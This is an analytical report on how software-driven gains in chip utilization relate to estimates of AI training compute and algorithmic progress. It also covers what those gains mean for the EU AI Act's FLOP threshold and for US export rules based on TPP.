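A count of tokens served includes the gain from software, but it also reflects changes in the model. An operator who replaces a 70-billion-weight model with one half its size can serve roughly twice as many tokens with no improvement in utilization. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning produces more tokens per question, so a rising token count doesn't necessarily mean users are getting more answers.

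### How an analyst can miss the gain or count it twice

Outsiders rarely know a company's utilization, so they often assume a typical value. An analyst who assumed 40% in both years would calculate 2.50 × 10²⁶ FLOP each time. That is 11% too high for the old software and 12% too low for the new, so the analyst would see no growth between them.

If an analyst omits a software speedup from the compute estimates and then compares the models, the later one will seem better than its estimated compute can explain, and the difference will look like algorithmic progress. The total for effective compute will be right, but the split between compute and algorithmic progress will be wrong.

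Double counting is easiest when one source gives FLOP and another gives speed. Suppose an analyst correctly calculates the FLOP of two training runs from model size and training data. The second run's FLOP is already 27% higher because the chips ran faster, so multiplying it by a "software gain" of 1.27 counts the speedup twice and gives a total increase of 61%.

A change of number format can also be counted twice. The 1.42-fold speedup measured on the GB200 already includes the effect of FP4's higher peak, so doubling the peak for the move to FP4 and then multiplying by 1.42, for a total of 2.84, counts that effect twice. The same error can occur with an index that rates chips by modeled or measured performance, since the ratings may already include the effect of good software.

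An analyst can avoid these errors by first converting everything to FLOP performed, then multiplying only by an efficiency figure that is a ratio of FLOP. A speedup measured in hours, dollars or tokens per second doesn't qualify, because it may include gains from better hardware utilization.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The first widely used estimate deliberately excluded utilization. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the FLOP needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images the model had to process. By 2019 the total had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

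Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This is the product of a 300,000-fold growth in training FLOP and a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

Hernandez and Brown say their 44-fold figure may be too low because it leaves out gains such as lower precision, higher GPU utilization and better kernels. But leaving them out is correct when the figure is multiplied by training FLOP to get effective compute. Faster chips and software let a company perform more FLOP in the same time, so an accurate count of training FLOP already includes these gains.

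The same paper shows how much the choice of unit can change the result. The FLOP needed to reach the accuracy of ResNet-50, a later image classifier, fell tenfold. In DawnBench, a public contest, the cost of reaching that accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Cost also reflects lower cloud prices, newer chips and higher utilization. The two figures cover different periods, so dividing one by the other would not cleanly measure the effect of those other factors.

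For language models, the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of weights (*N*), its amount of training data (*D*) and its publication date. The date term captures how much less *N* and *D* later models needed for the same error. To convert this into compute, they used the approximation:

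training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over those years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold.

Chip speed and running time don't appear in the formula, so a faster kernel can raise measured algorithmic progress only indirectly. Ho and colleagues name FlashAttention in their introduction as one of the innovations behind that progress. It made training on longer texts practical, and a model that sees more context makes smaller errors. By the paper's rough calculation, longer contexts could have reduced errors by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did. A gain in utilization can therefore become a gain in measured algorithmic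 efficiency if developers use it to improve the model.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) draws the boundary more explicitly, excluding FlashAttention from its measure because it reduces time and energy "without changing FLOP counts". Its estimate of algorithmic progress is also lower, at about 2.1-fold per year, or 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this comes from two changes. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the basis of today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

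Both changes help more at larger scale, so the measured rate depends on the baseline. If developers keep training larger mixture-of-experts models but nobody invents anything new, efficiency relative to an LSTM still grows by about 63% a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, while efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says analysts may mistake the growing benefit of one old invention for the effect of many new ones.

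Their experiments also show that multiplying separately measured gains can overstate the total. Improvements whose separate effects multiply to a factor of 21.7 gave only 7.9 when combined. Gains from kernel and scheduling changes can also combine to less than their product, for example when removing idle time pushes a GPU to its power limit.

Estimates from prices are harder to fit into the formula. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold per year. To isolate algorithmic gains, it looks only at open models, which reduces the effect of competition between their developers, and divides by the fall in hardware prices, leaving about threefold per year. This "algorithmic" figure still appears to include gains from better serving software on the same hardware, because dividing by hardware prices doesn't remove them.

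Software speedups could account for a large part of the fall in price or almost none of it. The GB300's server throughput on DeepSeek-R1 rose about 2.4-fold in its first year, which alone would explain most of a threefold fall in price. The H200, with more mature software, gained nothing on the same model over four months of SemiAnalysis's tests. Multiplying the threefold rate by a separate gain in serving speed would count that gain twice.

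More recent estimates use benchmark scores for finished models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures how capability rises with compute among models with the same training recipe, then attributes the remaining gains to algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each capability level. Both use training FLOP, so in principle they separate utilization from algorithms. In practice, the separation depends on the accuracy of the compute estimates, many of which assume a utilization rate.

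| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Are utilization gains left out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | FLOP for a given image accuracy | 1.7x | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues | Weights and data for a given error | 2.8x | Yes, except through longer contexts |
| Gundlach and colleagues | FLOP for a given error | 2.1x | Yes |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price for a given score | 3x | Apparently not |
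| MIRI | FLOP for a given capability | 60x | Yes, if the FLOP estimates are right |

A survey in Epoch AI's newsletter found published estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold per year, a spread far larger than any software gain on a fixed chip. The author's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The author attributes much of the gain to better training data, which the formula also counts as algorithmic efficiency. A 27% error in utilization makes little difference to a figure this uncertain.

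### Epoch AI's counts of compute and chips

Epoch AI is a research institute that maintains public databases of AI models and chips. For training compute, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues had set out in an earlier guide:

- Count the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data.
- Multiply chip time by the chip's peak FLOP/s and an estimated utilization, typically 30–50%.

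Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because estimating compute from chip time usually requires a guess about utilization. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model, it had to use chip time, multiplying 2,500 days on one V100 by the chip's 16-bit peak of 125 teraFLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the true utilization was 38%, the run performed 27% more FLOP than estimated. Even the most reliable entries in the database are uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, so a 27% gain can't be detected for a single model.

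The database doesn't adjust for number format either. It counts an FP8 FLOP the same as a 32-bit one, although the FP8 FLOP takes less time and energy. This is reasonable for the formula, since the larger number of FLOP performed already reflects the benefit of the smaller format.

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth of training compute since 2018. Chip speed rose 1.41-fold per year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. Epoch AI left utilization out of its main breakdown because only 22 models had usable data. It estimated that utilization rose about 1.1-fold per year (90% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for about 7% of the growth. This is the best direct estimate of how much software has changed utilization at the frontier, and it is consistent with no change.

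Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip model into H100-equivalents by comparing peak 8-bit operations per second, and calls the result "an imperfect proxy". By this measure, an AMD MI300X counts as about 1.3 H100s, although the two were about equally fast in their first joint MLPerf round. An H200 counts as exactly one H100, although it was up to 28% faster at serving Llama 2 70B. Both conversions stay the same when AMD or Nvidia releases new software.

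Epoch AI uses the same unit for its September 2026 estimates of how much compute the leading developers use. These estimates therefore reflect each developer's capacity, so two developers with equal totals could perform quite different amounts of useful arithmetic.

### Software gains beside the growth in chips and algorithms

A 27% gain in a year is small compared with the other trends. The last column shows how long each quantity takes to grow by 27%.

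| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to grow by 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models (Epoch AI) | 4.2x | 2.0 months |
| Total AI chip capacity (Epoch AI) | 3.3x | 2.4 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8x | 2.8 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1x | 3.9 months |
| Utilization in frontier training (Epoch AI) | 1.1x | 30 months |

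The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute slightly higher, at about fivefold per year. At either rate, a year of software work on the H100 gave a speedup equal to about two months of growth in training compute.

In absolute terms the gain is still large, because it applies to chips that people have already bought. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI chip capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If all of it became 27% faster, that would be like adding four million H100s without new factories or power plants. The real gain from a year of software improvements is surely smaller, since older chips gain little and most operators don't run Nvidia's best-tuned code.

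Speedups in serving are closer to the other trends. The 2.4-fold gain in one year on the GB300 is about as large as a year of algorithmic progress as estimated by Gundlach and colleagues and by Ho and colleagues. However, that gain was for a new chip running a new kind of model under response-time limits, and the offline gain was only 1.6-fold.

### Do the gains compound?

Effective compute is the product of chips, utilization and algorithmic efficiency, so if each doubles, effective compute rises eightfold. It is much less clear whether utilization can keep growing year after year.

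Utilization can't exceed 100%. If the H100's utilization on GPT-3 grew 27% per year from 36%, it would reach that limit in a little over four years. The practical limit is lower, and the H100's progress on GPT-3 nearly stopped after one year. Few smaller number formats are left to adopt, now that training in four bits works.

However, new chips, formats and models keep reopening the gap between actual and peak throughput. FlashAttention-2 reached up to 73% of the A100's peak but only 35% of the H100's. Utilization on Llama 3.1 405B fell when Nvidia switched to FP4. DeepSeek-R1 started at an estimated 1.4% utilization on the GB300 in the server scenario. Engineers therefore keep finding room for improvement, and owners of each new chip can expect a similar series of gains.

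But repeated gains are not the same as compounding ones. Take three invented chip generations with peaks of 1, 2 and 4, and suppose that software raises utilization from 36% to 47% during the life of each. From the first day of the first chip to the last day of the third, speed grows by:

4 × 47 ÷ 36 = 5.2

Over many generations, nearly all the growth comes from higher peaks, and software adds a single factor of about 1.3, because utilization falls each time a new chip arrives. Multiplying the peak ratio by the software gain of all three generations gives 4 × 1.31³, or about 9.0, which is too high because it leaves out those falls.

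The gains would compound if each generation started at a higher utilization than the last, which is possible because engineers carry methods over from older chips. Nvidia's dense language-model tests show little sign of this. The H100 began at 36% of its FP8 peak in 2023, and the GB200 was at 39% of its own in June 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1-fold growth per year is compatible with a slow rise. At that rate, utilization would take about 11 years to go from 36% to 100%.

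Software has probably contributed more to AI progress than the flat trend in utilization suggests, although nobody has measured how much more. The number of chips in frontier runs has grown 1.69-fold per year, and larger systems lose more time to communication, so utilization would probably have fallen without new software.

AI itself may speed up the cycle. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped optimize the company's serving software, which cut total serving costs by 20%. That is equivalent to a 1.25-fold gain in output per dollar. OpenAI also reports that the model improved speculative decoding, which made token generation over 15% more efficient. Writing for OpenAI in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) argues more broadly that chips, software, models and products improve one another, so progress "compounds fastest" when all advance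 together.

The argument is plausible for the system as a whole, since better models can help design better chips and training methods. For utilization, AI-written kernels mainly shorten the time a new chip spends running poor software, which raises its average speed over its life but not its peak. Serving has more room for gains than training, but a forecast that extended the GB300's first-year serving gain over several years would still soon exceed what the chip can do.

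Long-term forecasts are therefore safer if they treat training utilization as a level between 30% and 50% rather than as a source of steady growth. Forecasts for a new chip's first year or two, however, should include a software gain.

### The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra safety duties. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* adds that developers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold.

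The threshold doesn't move when software improves, but reaching it takes less chip time:

| 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s | June 2023 software | June 2024 software |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 3.9 million | 3.1 million |
| Days on 10,000 GPUs | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Cost at $1.42 per GPU-hour | $5.5 million | $4.4 million |

A 27% gain in speed cuts chip time by 21% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.27), so more developers can afford runs above the rule's threshold. The gain doesn't weaken the rule itself, since a given model takes the same number of FLOP on fast or slow software. A regulator trying to spot runs above the threshold from the number of chips and days of use would need an up-to-date figure for utilization.

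Developers may also need to estimate training compute. The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July describe a hardware-based and an architecture-based method, much like Epoch AI's two. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that estimates from either method must be accurate to within 30%.

Suppose a run performs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 46% utilization, but the developer uses the hardware-based method with an old utilization figure of 36%. The estimate is then 0.94 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. This 22% error is within the permitted margin but changes the legal result. Counting operations from the model's design avoids the problem.

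Algorithmic efficiency is a greater challenge to a fixed threshold. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP would need about an eighth as much two years later. Individual developers can move faster. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP, roughly half what GPT-3 took. It also reports that a run ten times larger outperformed every public open base model at predicting text. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so even the larger run used less than a fifth of the EU threshold.

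At the same time, growing budgets push more models over any fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. A fixed threshold will therefore include more models that are no longer near the frontier, while some capable models stay below it. Faster kernels also help more models cross the threshold, but they don't help capable models stay below it.

### US export limits

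US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which Epoch AI describes as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. With operations in trillions, the H100's TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = about 15,800

PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists TPP thresholds of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600, some of which apply together with a limit on performance density. The H100 far exceeds all three, so exporting it to a restricted country requires a license.

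In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made it easier to get licenses to export some chips to China and Macau. The agency now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The conditions include independent testing in a US laboratory before export, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Applications to send the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

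Neither limit depends on software, so a chip that qualifies when sold still qualifies after an update makes it 27% faster. TPP also stays the same when a switch to a smaller format halves the number of bits and doubles peak throughput. The GB200 has a TPP of about 40,000 in both FP8 and FP4, although FP4 contributed to a 1.42-fold gain in training speed.

A limit on peak performance already allows for the best possible kernels and scheduling, so it isn't a loophole that 10,000 exported chips may later do the work of 12,700. Better software can at most roughly double the speed of an H200 that trains at 46% of its peak in the same format. Officials can use the peak to find the most arithmetic a shipment could perform, and multiply it by a realistic utilization to estimate how much it will probably perform.

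The peak gives no such guarantee for serving. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, as only 0.15 H100s, which corresponds to a TPP of just under 2,400. But the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, and bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text. The January 2026 rule covers bandwidth as well as TPP, but bandwidth limits only how often a chip can read a model's weights. Larger batches and multi-token prediction produce more tokens from each read, so software can keep raising an exported chip's output without changing its TPP or bandwidth.
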